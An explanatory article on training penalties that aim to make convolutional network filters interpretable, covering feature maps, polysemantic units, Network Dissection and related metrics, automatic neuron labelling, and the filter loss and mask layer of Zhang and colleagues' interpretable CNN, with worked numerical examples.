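# Penalties on filter responses that aim to make convolutional networks interpretable

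## Filters, feature maps and penalties on activations

A convolutional neural network is an image classifier made of layers of small pattern detectors, or filters, whose settings it learns from labelled examples. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, credits these networks with the breakthrough on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and says they are still a cornerstone of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformers. Ordinary training rewards the network only for correct answers, so nothing in it makes an individual filter represent something a person could name. Researchers, many of them working between 2017 and 2024, have tried to change this by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows when the filters' responses lack some property that is expected to make the filters easier to understand. A low penalty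 does not establish that people actually understand them better.

### From image to feature map

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, then shifts the grid along and repeats. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives an example with a 3×3 input with the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and a 2×2 filter with the rows 0 1 and 2 3. In the top left corner, the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. These four numbers, arranged by position in a 2×2 grid, are the filter's feature map.

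The same chapter builds an edge detector from two weights, 1 and −1. The example image is white (1) with a black band (0) down the middle, and every row of the feature map is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. The 1 marks the change from white to black, and the −1 marks the change back to white. Most networks then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This removes the −1, so the filter now detects only white-to-black edges. The numbers in the map after ReLU are the filter's activations. The weights can also be learned. Starting from random values, one run in the chapter reaches 1.04 and −0.93 after ten steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

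A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each filter above the first layer takes all the feature maps of the layer below as input. Filters low in the network detect edges and simple textures, so filters higher up can combine these to detect something like a paw or a beak.

The region of the image that can affect an activation is called its receptive field, and it grows in higher layers. Two stacked layers of 2×2 filters give a receptive field of 3×3 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated the width for the final feature maps of well-known architectures: 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. In the more recent networks on their list, the receptive field usually covers the whole image. These widths are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive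 Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve, and that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. A high activation therefore shows roughly where in the image the pattern lies, but not its outline.

### Why a mixed filter is hard to explain

At the top of the network a classifier turns the last feature maps into one score per class. The simplest arrangement is the one that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied. It pools each feature map into a single number $F_k$, by summing or averaging over all locations, and then takes a weighted sum for each class $c$:

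$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

The weight $w_k^c$ is how much filter $k$ counts towards class $c$, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. AlexNet and VGG originally had several fully connected layers here, which are much harder to follow. When Zhou and colleagues removed them, classification got worse by only 1–2% in most cases.

With this formula, a person can in principle explain a prediction by listing the filters that contributed most. The list is only as useful as the person's description of what each filter detects. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the legs of a cat. If its weight for "cat" is 0.5 and its pooled response is 4 both for a photograph showing only the legs and for one showing the head, it adds 2 to the cat score each time. That contribution doesn't show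 whether the network relied on the head or the legs.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit in the network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that the three do not share some subtle look, because images synthesised to excite the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of thing, while a monosemantic unit responds to one. Polysemantic units also make the weights between layers harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. However, a unit can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a unit that combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog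 heads, and it is not polysemantic because both are dog heads.

Olah and colleagues explain polysemantic units by superposition, in which a network with more features than units spreads a feature over several units that mainly detect other features. They traced a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 and found that the next layer spreads its signal over units that mainly detect dogs. This saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduces the effect in small artificial networks. A shortage of units is probably not the only cause, though, since *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when there are more units than features.

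To the extent that mixing saves units, penalizing it removes something that helps the network with its task, so choosing the penalty's strength involves a tradeoff between interpretability and task performance.

### The loss and one step of training

Nearly all the methods share one general form:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, P(\text{activations})$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how wrong the predictions are, $P$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. This type of penalty needs no special software. *Layer weight regularizers*, a documentation page for the popular programming library Keras, lists a penalty on a layer's output as a standard option.

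A training step starts with a forward pass. The network processes a batch of images, and the program computes the task loss from the predictions and the penalty from the feature maps. It then works backwards and finds, for each activation $x_{ij}$, how much the total loss would change if that activation rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Because the total loss is a sum, so is its gradient, as Zhang and colleagues write out for their own method:

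$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial x_{ij}} + \lambda \frac{\partial P}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The gradient of the task loss reaches the feature map from the classifier through any layers in between, and the gradient of the penalty starts at the feature map itself. Their sum determines how the filter's weights change and propagates back to the layers below.

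The simplest penalty on the cat filter is the sum of all its activations, which has a gradient of +1 for every activation above zero. In one photograph, the filter responds to a head, and recognising the cat depends on that response. The task gradient is −0.3, so raising the activation would lower the task loss. In a second photograph, the filter responds to legs, but other filters have already identified the cat, so the task gradient is only −0.05. Training moves an activation against its total gradient, strengthening the response if the total is negative and weakening it if the total is positive.

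| λ | Total gradient, head | Total gradient, legs | Push on the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.29 | −0.04 | Both responses grow |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | +0.05 | Head response grows, leg response shrinks |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.45 | Both responses shrink |

With λ at 0.01, the filter develops much as it would in a standard network, meaning the same architecture trained on the same data without the penalty. At 0.1, the penalty works as intended and shrinks the filter's response to legs. The penalty does not itself distinguish heads from legs; the leg response shrinks because it was less useful for the task. The separation may also be incomplete, because the filter applies the same weights at every location and in every image. If both responses depend partly on fur, weakening one weakens the other.

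At 0.5, training pushes the filter's output toward zero on every image. ReLU passes no gradient back where its output is zero, so a filter that outputs zero on every training image gets no gradient from either part of the loss, and stays inactive unless changes in lower layers make its output positive again. If this happens to every filter, the penalty reaches its minimum of zero and the classifier gives every image the same scores. Other penalties have different trivial solutions, but with any of them, too large a λ risks that training will reduce the penalty at the expense of the task.

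Values of λ from different publications are not comparable, because the effect of λ depends on the penalty formula it multiplies. Doubling a penalty and halving its λ, for example, leaves training unchanged. Zhang and colleagues set λ to five millionths of the filter's average peak activation and kept updating it during training. That small value does not by itself show that their penalty was weak.

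The choice of layer also matters. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) adds its penalty to one high layer in each of six architectures, on the grounds that filters there are more likely to represent object parts or image regions. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later version of Zhang and colleagues' work, states that their loss suits only high layers, because low layers usually represent textures.

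### Neighbouring methods

Weight decay also adds a term to the loss, but the term depends on the weights alone. Lecture slides from RPI, the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, give the update for the usual squared form:

$$w' = (1 - 2\alpha\epsilon)\,w - \epsilon \nabla J$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\alpha$ the strength of the decay and $\nabla J$ the gradient of the task loss. Every weight shrinks by the same fraction at each step, whatever the images contain. An activation penalty depends on what the filter does with actual images. The two can usefully go together. Halve a filter's weights and bias, double the classifier's weights for it, and all the class scores stay the same while the sum of its activations falls by half. The penalty has improved and the filter responds to exactly what it responded to before. Weight decay makes this dodge more expensive, since it charges for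 the doubled weights.

Penalties on input gradients limit how fast an output changes when the image changes. In lecture slides, Bunescu compares them with activation penalties for autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. A sparse autoencoder keeps the average activation of its hidden units low, while a contractive one keeps those units from changing much when the input changes. A filter that outputs 5 for every image would therefore receive a large sparsity penalty but no contractive penalty. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2017 method by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez that constrains a model's explanations and, unlike most activation penalties, requires people to label the parts of the input that are relevant to each output.

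A structural change alters the network's calculation itself and remains after training, whereas a penalty applies only during training. A gate, for instance, multiplies a whole feature map by a number between zero and one, while a mask suppresses part of a map. Suppose one row of the cat filter's map is 0, 5, 0, 0, 3, with the head at 5 and a leg at 3. A mask that keeps only the neighbourhood of the peak turns the row into 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. The filter now appears to detect only the head, but its weights have not changed. If the head is out of view in another photograph, the leg becomes the peak and the mask lets it through. A successful penalty changes the weights so that the leg no longer excites the filter.

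Most work on interpretability studies a trained network without changing it. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, distinguish methods that visualise or diagnose a trained network from methods that train one to have interpretable units, and found only a few studies of the second kind at the time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, likewise class mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of a network's internal computations, as a method applied after training. Sparse autoencoders are a borderline case. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes them as using a sparsity penalty, but the penalty acts on the units of a second network fitted to the first one's activations, so the original network's filters remain as mixed as before.

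### Penalties that come with a structural change

Many published methods combine a penalty with a change to the network's architecture. The interpretable CNN of Zhang and colleagues adds a loss on each filter, a mask and an extra convolutional layer. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) describes a network for data from quantum experiments, with a purpose-built architecture of separate branches and a penalty on their outputs that suppresses the branches the task does not need. If such a network beats a standard one on some measure of interpretability, either the penalty or the architecture could be responsible.

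Training four networks would separate the effects of the penalty and the structural change: one with neither, one with only the penalty, one with only the structural change, and one with both. Without that comparison, it helps to check where the researchers took their measurements. Zhang and colleagues computed one of their two main scores, the overlap between a filter's active region and a labelled object part, on feature maps that had already passed through the mask. Some of the gain on that score could therefore come from the mask cleaning up the feature maps rather than from a change in what the filters learned.

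The penalties aim for four properties. First, each filter should respond to one object part, such as a cat's head, wherever it appears in the image, and not to other parts, such as the legs. Second, different filters should respond to different things, so that a layer doesn't have ten filters for the head and none for the tail. Third, each filter should respond to only one class, so a filter for cats should stay near zero for cars, whichever part of the cat activates it. Fourth, responses should be sparse, with most activations at zero on any given image, so that a person has only a few to account for.

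## How the meaning of a filter is measured

To find out whether a penalty has given the filters these properties, researchers need to measure what each filter responds to. They usually do this by comparing its feature maps with images in which people have outlined and named things.

### Network Dissection

The best-known measure of this kind comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which merged several image collections into one, called Broden. Broden has labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. The method scores every filter against every concept in four steps.

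1. Run all the images through the network, collect the filter's activations at every location, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between the grid points.
3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the filter's mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels $L_c(x)$ that carry the label $c$, using intersection over union (IoU), with both areas summed over the images:

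$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

In this small example, three images contain a labelled head, and the areas are in pixels:

| Image | Mask | Head | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 150 | 40 | 170 |

The IoU is 40/170, or about 0.24. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, they assign the filter the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its filters detect, so ten filters for heads count once.

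A threshold of 0.04 is low. Two regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area to reach it. But the masks are small by design, which limits the IoU. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The count is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to estimating how many filters a person would understand.

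They also asked paid raters to check the labels against the image patches that activated each filter most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, 194 of the 256 filters had a human-written description that raters had confirmed. For these filters, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of the human-written ones in a second check. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels, against 82% of the human-written ones, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. A filter for something that Broden doesn't include will score badly in any layer, however consistent it is.

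### Rotating the filters

Naming individual filters is worthwhile only if they are easier to name than arbitrary mixtures of filters. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that there was no difference. Bau and colleagues tested this by using a random rotation to replace the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 weighted mixtures of them.

Suppose one filter responds to heads, with activation $h$, and another responds to wheels, with activation $w$. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees replaces them with $(h+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w-h)/\sqrt{2}$. The first mixture responds to both heads and wheels. The next layer can reverse the rotation and recover $h$ and $w$, so no information is lost and the network's predictions stay the same.

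The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and partial rotations reduced the number less. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks in a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), and the number of detectors fell in both. They also retrained the top layers of a scene network, which raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original filters and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The classifier could therefore learn about equally well from mixed filters.

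A network's accuracy therefore cannot be used to tell whether its filters have nameable meanings. The result is also encouraging for penalties, because it shows that some mixing could be removed without reducing performance on the task. Superposition is a harder case because no rotation can give each feature its own filter.

### What else changes the score

Ordinary training choices can also change the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet variants on the same scenes, with and without dropout and batch normalisation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's output to a standard range, using the mean and spread of the current batch.

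| Variant | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, three repeats | about 50.0% | Similar numbers each time |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Significantly fewer |

So the most accurate variant was the least interpretable by this measure. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the filters into mixtures, but they did not test this intuition.

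The number of detectors also depends on layer width. Replacing AlexNet's fully connected layers with simple averaging and widening its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters produced many more detectors and lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 filters, added few new concepts. In the longer study, ResNet had the most unique detectors of the architectures, but VGG had the most in proportion to its number of filters. A fair test of a penalty should therefore compare the penalized network with a standard network of the same width, trained with the same settings.

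### Three measures for object parts

Network Dissection covers everything from colours to scenes. For filters that should represent object parts, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* defines narrower measures.

**Part interpretability** keeps the 0.5% threshold but calculates the IoU separately for each image, and requires it to exceed 0.2. For filter $f$ and part $k$, let $P_{f,k}$ be the share of images containing the part in which the filter passes. The filter's score is that of its best part:

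$$P_f = \max_k P_{f,k}$$

Because the score counts only a filter's best part, it measures how reliably the filter finds that part but doesn't fall if the filter also finds others. For example, a filter that covers the head in six of ten cat photographs and the legs in the other four scores 0.6, the same as a filter that covers the head in six and nothing in the rest. For networks that distinguish several classes, the calculation uses only images of the class that activates the filter most, so responses to other classes don't lower the score either.

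**Location instability** uses only the position of the filter's peak. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, its peak should stay at about the same distance from the head. With $p_k$ the position of a labelled landmark, $\hat{p}$ the position of the peak, and $w$ and $h$ the image's width and height, the instability for one landmark is the standard deviation of the scaled distance across images:

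$$D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_I\left[\frac{\lVert p_k - \hat{p} \rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}\right]}$$

The final figure is an average over landmarks and filters. For each filter and landmark, the calculation uses only the 100 images with the strongest responses.

In this example, three images each measure 300 by 400 pixels, so the diagonal is 500 pixels, and the landmark is the head. One filter responds to the shoulder. The other peaks on the head in two images and on a leg in the third.

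| Filter | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 100 px = 0.20 | 110 px = 0.22 | 90 px = 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Head or leg | 10 px = 0.02 | 200 px = 0.40 | 15 px = 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.177 |

The mixed filter's instability is about eleven times as high. However, the formula ignores direction. A filter whose peak was 100 pixels to the left of the head in one image and 100 pixels below it in the next would count as perfectly stable. Averaging over two or three landmarks reduces this problem. A filter could also score fairly well without detecting any part. If its peak always fell in the middle of the image, the distance would vary only as much as the landmark's position, and cropping the images around the animal limits that variation.

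**Semantic purity** is the share of a filter's activation that falls within the area the mask would keep around the peak. It is calculated from the feature map before the mask layer is applied. In the row 0, 5, 0, 0, 3 from the earlier cat example, the mask keeps only the 5, so the purity is 5/8, or 0.625. If training reduced the leg response from 3 to 1, purity would rise to 5/6, or about 0.83.

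On a 14×14 map with the usual settings, the mask keeps at most 25 of the 196 cells, so activation spread evenly over the map would give a purity of about 0.13. The published value pools all the filters of a layer before dividing, which gives strongly active filters more weight. Purity can be computed without labels, but this means that a compact response to a patch of background also counts as pure. Purity is also close to what the interpretable CNN's filter loss directly rewards, so a high value mainly confirms that the training worked as designed.

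The other two measures require images with labelled parts. Location instability needs only the positions of landmarks, which are available for 30 animal categories in one collection and for birds in another. Part interpretability needs the outlines of the parts, and the published scores come from a collection with six kinds of animal.

### Hard cases

A filter can have a precise meaning for which there is no word. Suppose one filter responds to exactly the upper half of every cat's head. Its IoU with the whole head is 0.5, so it passes both thresholds and receives the roughly correct label "head". Suppose another responds to one ear, which covers a tenth of the head. The six-animal collection is evaluated with ears merged into heads, so this filter's IoU is 0.1 and its part interpretability is zero, although it is just as consistent as the first. Its location instability would be low and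 its purity high. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* states that most of its filters are expected to represent such unnamed regions, and lists as an advantage of location instability that it does not require the regions to have names.

Snakes cause the opposite problem, because a perfect filter can appear moderately unstable. A filter that always peaks on the snake's head has zero instability for that landmark, but the distance from the peak to the tail depends on how the snake is lying. If that distance is 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 of the diagonal in three images, the instability is 0.21 for the tail and about 0.10 on average over both landmarks. The overlap measures rate this filter correctly. The same paper acknowledges that head and tail cannot serve as landmarks for snakes.

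The most serious case is a filter that responds to one concept at its highest activations and to others below them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found one in ResNet-50, unit 136, which responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Network Dissection and part interpretability discard everything below the top 0.5% of activations, and location instability uses only the peak in the top 100 images, so a filter like this can do well on all three. Purity would fall if both responses occurred in the same image, but not if they occurred in different images.

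Lower activations matter because they also affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that most strongly activated a unit accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, estimated how common polysemantic units are. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for the best label for each range. Mu and Andreas had earlier found that 31% of units were polysemantic at their highest activations. Across all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of the 128 units they inspected to be polysemantic, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. In the lowest range, 93% of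 units received generic labels such as "black or blue or grey", which untrained networks also produce, so not every weak activation has a hidden meaning.

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* criticises Network Dissection for analysing only the top 0.5% of a filter's activations, and says that most of them should be explainable. But its own part interpretability score uses the same cut-off.

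Judging a filter by eye from its top images is no more reliable. Zhou and colleagues show a head detector from their rotated network whose top image patches look entirely consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than the best original filter's.

### Automatic labels without a fixed vocabulary

Later methods replace Broden's list with models that connect images and language. MILAN (2022) uses a captioning network trained to describe the images that most activate a unit. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, to choose a unit's label from a large set of candidate words. MAIA (2024) is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test guesses about what a unit detects.

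*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a unit by testing concepts on generated images. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a better concept, and this loop runs ten times. For one unit, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". A final step looks for a more general term, such as "physical exercise".

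LINE's labels reach an average AUC of 0.95, which is roughly the chance that a generated picture of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a picture from a reference set. But a high AUC doesn't show that the label is complete. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example that helps explain why. A unit that responds to pets is tested on images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it is active on the first three.

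| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a filter responds to pets. Checking only the images that activate it makes "animal" look as good a label as "pet", because all pets are animals. Checking only images of the concept, as a test with generated pictures does, makes "dog" look just as good, because all dogs are pets. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by randomly removing correct concept labels or adding false ones, which should lower the score. Only five methods passed reliably, including IoU and correlation, and AUC failed. Network Dissection's choice of IoU is therefore well supported, although its 0.5% cut-off is not.

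LINE reports the correlation between a unit's activation on each image and another model's estimate of how well the label fits the image. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the correlation was only about 0.08, although the AUC was 0.97. The three competing methods had even lower correlations.

Human ratings give similar results. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five labelling methods on 200 units from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Raters marked which images contained the labelled concept, including images that activated the unit only weakly. The average correlation between their ratings and the activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Even at 0.19, a label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's response. Raters erred in about 13% of judgements, which probably lowered the correlations somewhat.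 The best method, Linear Explanations, fits its labels to the whole range of activations. Two methods based on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones, partly because they describe only the images that activate a unit most, which makes their labels too specific. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests a different remedy, adding contrastive examples to the prompts of vision-language models.

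Labels also depend on which images the researchers happen to use. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured score can lie from its true value. For an IoU that counts whole images, the margin is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a larger error. With 100 such images and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.14. Choosing the best of many labels makes it wider, because a wrong label can win by luck. For a vocabulary the size of Broden's, $\delta$ has to be divided by 1,197, and the margin grows to 0.23. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually smaller. Yan and colleagues recommend repeating the labelling on many random resamples of the images and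 reporting a set of candidate labels, with a guaranteed probability that the right one is among them.

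## One object part per filter

The interpretable CNN of Zhang and colleagues adds a penalty called the filter loss, a mask layer, and one extra convolutional layer near the top of a standard image classifier. Each filter in the top layers should respond only to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. The training images have class labels but no part annotations, and nobody decides in advance which part each filter should represent.

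Part of the motivation is that a network can give correct answers for bad reasons. Zhang and colleagues mention a network that used the eyes to judge whether someone was wearing lipstick. If each filter represented one object part, a person could spot this kind of mistake from the list of active filters.

### Templates

The method assumes that a part appears at most once in an image. A good feature map should then have a single compact peak where the part is, or stay empty if the part is absent. In a map with $n$ rows and $n$ columns the peak can be in $n^2$ places, and Zhang and colleagues define an ideal map, or positive template, for each of them. The template $T_\mu$ for location $\mu$ has this value in row $i$ and column $j$:

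$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j]-\mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

The distance $\lVert [i,j]-\mu \rVert_1$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between the two cells. The settings are $\tau = 0.5/n^2$ and $\beta = 4$. A template equals $\tau$ at its own location and falls with distance to a minimum of $-\tau$. The negative values are meant to penalize activations away from the peak. An additional template, $T^-$, equals $-\tau$ everywhere and represents an image without the part. A 14×14 map therefore has 197 templates.

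The fit between a feature map $x$ and a template is the sum of their products, cell by cell:

$$s(x,T) = \sum_{ij} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}$$

On a 3×3 map, $\tau$ is 0.5/9. In units of $\tau$, the rows of the centre template are (−1, −1/3, −1), (−1/3, 1, −1/3) and (−1, −1/3, −1). A feature map with a 9 at the centre and zeros elsewhere scores 9 × 0.5/9 = 0.5 against this template. A map with the same total activation split equally between the top left and bottom right corners, 4.5 in each, scores 0 against the template for either corner, because one activation adds 0.25 and the other subtracts 0.25. Both maps score −0.5 against the negative template.

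An exponential turns the scores into likelihoods:

$$p(x|T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\big(s(x,T)\big), \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x' \in X}\exp\big(s(x',T)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the set of maps that the filter produces on the training images, so each template's likelihoods sum to one over all the maps. Zhang and colleagues give each positive template a prior probability of $\alpha/n^2$ and the negative template $1-\alpha$. They set $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$, which makes all the priors equal.

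If the normalisers $Z_T$ are also equal, which is a simplification, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each template for a given map:

| Feature map | Best score | Probability of best template | Same, with activations ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 at the centre | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 4.5 in two opposite corners | 0 (two templates tie) | 0.14 each | 0.46 each |

With large activations, the single peak identifies one template almost with certainty, while the double peak leaves two equally good candidates.

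An empty map scores 0 against every template, so its likelihood under each template depends only on the normaliser. Every active map has a negative score against the negative template $T^-$, which keeps $Z_{T^-}$ small and raises the likelihood of empty maps under $T^-$.

### The filter loss

The filter loss is minus the mutual information between the filter's maps and the templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -MI(X;T) = -\sum_{T,\,x} p(T)\,p(x|T)\,\big[\log p(x|T) - \log p(x)\big]$$

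where $p(x) = \sum_T p(T)\,p(x|T)$. Mutual information measures how much a person who sees the feature map learns about which template applies. It is high if each map fits one template well and the others badly. The loss splits into three terms:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(T) + H(T'|X) + \sum_x p(T^+,x)\,H(T^+|X=x)$$

The first term is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prior. It is constant, so training cannot change it. The second is the uncertainty about whether the part is present at all, where $T'$ only distinguishes the negative template from the group of positive ones, $T^+$:

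$$H(T'|X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_{T \in \{T^-,\,T^+\}} p(T|x)\log p(T|x)$$

Zhang and colleagues interpret a low value as a filter that responds to only one class. The third term is the uncertainty about where the part is, given that it is present:

$$H(T^+|X=x) = -\sum_\mu q_\mu \log q_\mu, \qquad q_\mu = \frac{p(T_\mu|x)}{p(T^+|x)}$$

Both versions of the paper omit the minus sign from this entropy, which would make it negative. In the 3×3 example with the larger activations, the spatial entropy is 0.04 for the single peak and 1.04 for the double peak, using natural logarithms. The maximum is 2.20, when all nine locations are equally likely.

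The formula rules out two trivial solutions. A filter that never activates produces the same map for every image, so its mutual information is zero, the worst possible value. A filter that always peaks at the centre with the same strength also scores zero, because its map never depends on the image. However, increasing all activations usually improves the loss, as the last column of the table shows, even though the filter still responds to the same things.

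The two entropies have very different weights. On a 14×14 map, the negative template has a prior probability of only 1/197, so the uncertainty about presence cannot exceed about 0.03, while the mutual information as a whole can reach 5.28. The exact formula therefore barely penalizes a filter for responding to several classes. It also does not contain the class labels, which enter through an approximation used in training.

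### How training applies the loss

Training first assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most on average:

$$\hat c = \operatorname{argmax}_c \; \operatorname{mean}_{x=f(I):\, I \in I_c} \sum_{ij} x_{ij}$$

If a filter's total activation averages 12 on cats, 9 on dogs and 2 on cows, the filter is assigned to cats. Each image then gets one target template $\hat T$ during training. For a cat image, $\hat T$ is the positive template at the location of the filter's strongest activation, and for an image of any other animal it is the negative template, however strongly the filter responds.

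The exact gradient sums over all templates. Zhang and colleagues keep only the term for the target, because after the first stage of training it outweighs the others. Rearranged slightly, their approximation is

$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx -\,p(\hat T)\,\hat t_{ij}\; p(x|\hat T)\,\log\frac{p(x|\hat T)}{p(x)}$$

The leading minus sign comes from the derivation in the paper's appendix; the main text omits it. The logarithm is positive whenever the map fits its target better than it fits the average template. In that case, the filter loss raises activations where the target template is positive and lowers them where it is negative.

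In the map with two equal corners, suppose the top left is very slightly stronger. The template for that corner is $+\tau$ there and $-\tau$ in the opposite corner, so the loss pushes the two activations equally in opposite directions. If they move to 5.5 and 3.5, the score rises from 0 to 0.11. On an image of a dog, both would shrink. Unlike the simple activation penalty described earlier, the filter loss itself favours the strongest response in each image.

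The loss has no term that compares a filter's peak in one image with its peak in another. A filter that peaks on the head in one photograph and on a leg in the next can therefore have a very low filter loss, as long as each map has only one peak. Consistency comes indirectly, from photographs that show both parts. In those photographs, the filter produces two peaks, and the loss weakens the smaller one. Because the filter uses the same weights everywhere, it may gradually stop responding to legs in other photographs too. This works best if the head usually gives the stronger response. If the leg response is stronger about half the time, the weight updates partly cancel.

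The weight of the filter loss also changes during training. In the first version of the paper, the weight is the average peak activation multiplied by a constant. In the published version, it is proportional to that average divided by the current epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so the influence of the loss declines over time.

### The mask layer

The mask layer finds the strongest activation in each feature map, multiplies the map by the positive template for that location, and sets negative results to zero:

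$$x^{\text{masked}} = \max\{x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\, 0\}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication cell by cell. On a 14×14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from the peak, so the mask keeps at most 25 cells. Relative to the peak, the mask multiplies activations one, two and three steps away by 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14. On the 3×3 map with two equal corners, it removes one of the two completely.

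The trained network still applies the mask when it classifies new images. Since the class of a new image is unknown, the layer never uses the negative template. A cat filter given a photograph of a car therefore still passes on its strongest response, and the mask reduces the responses farther away from it.

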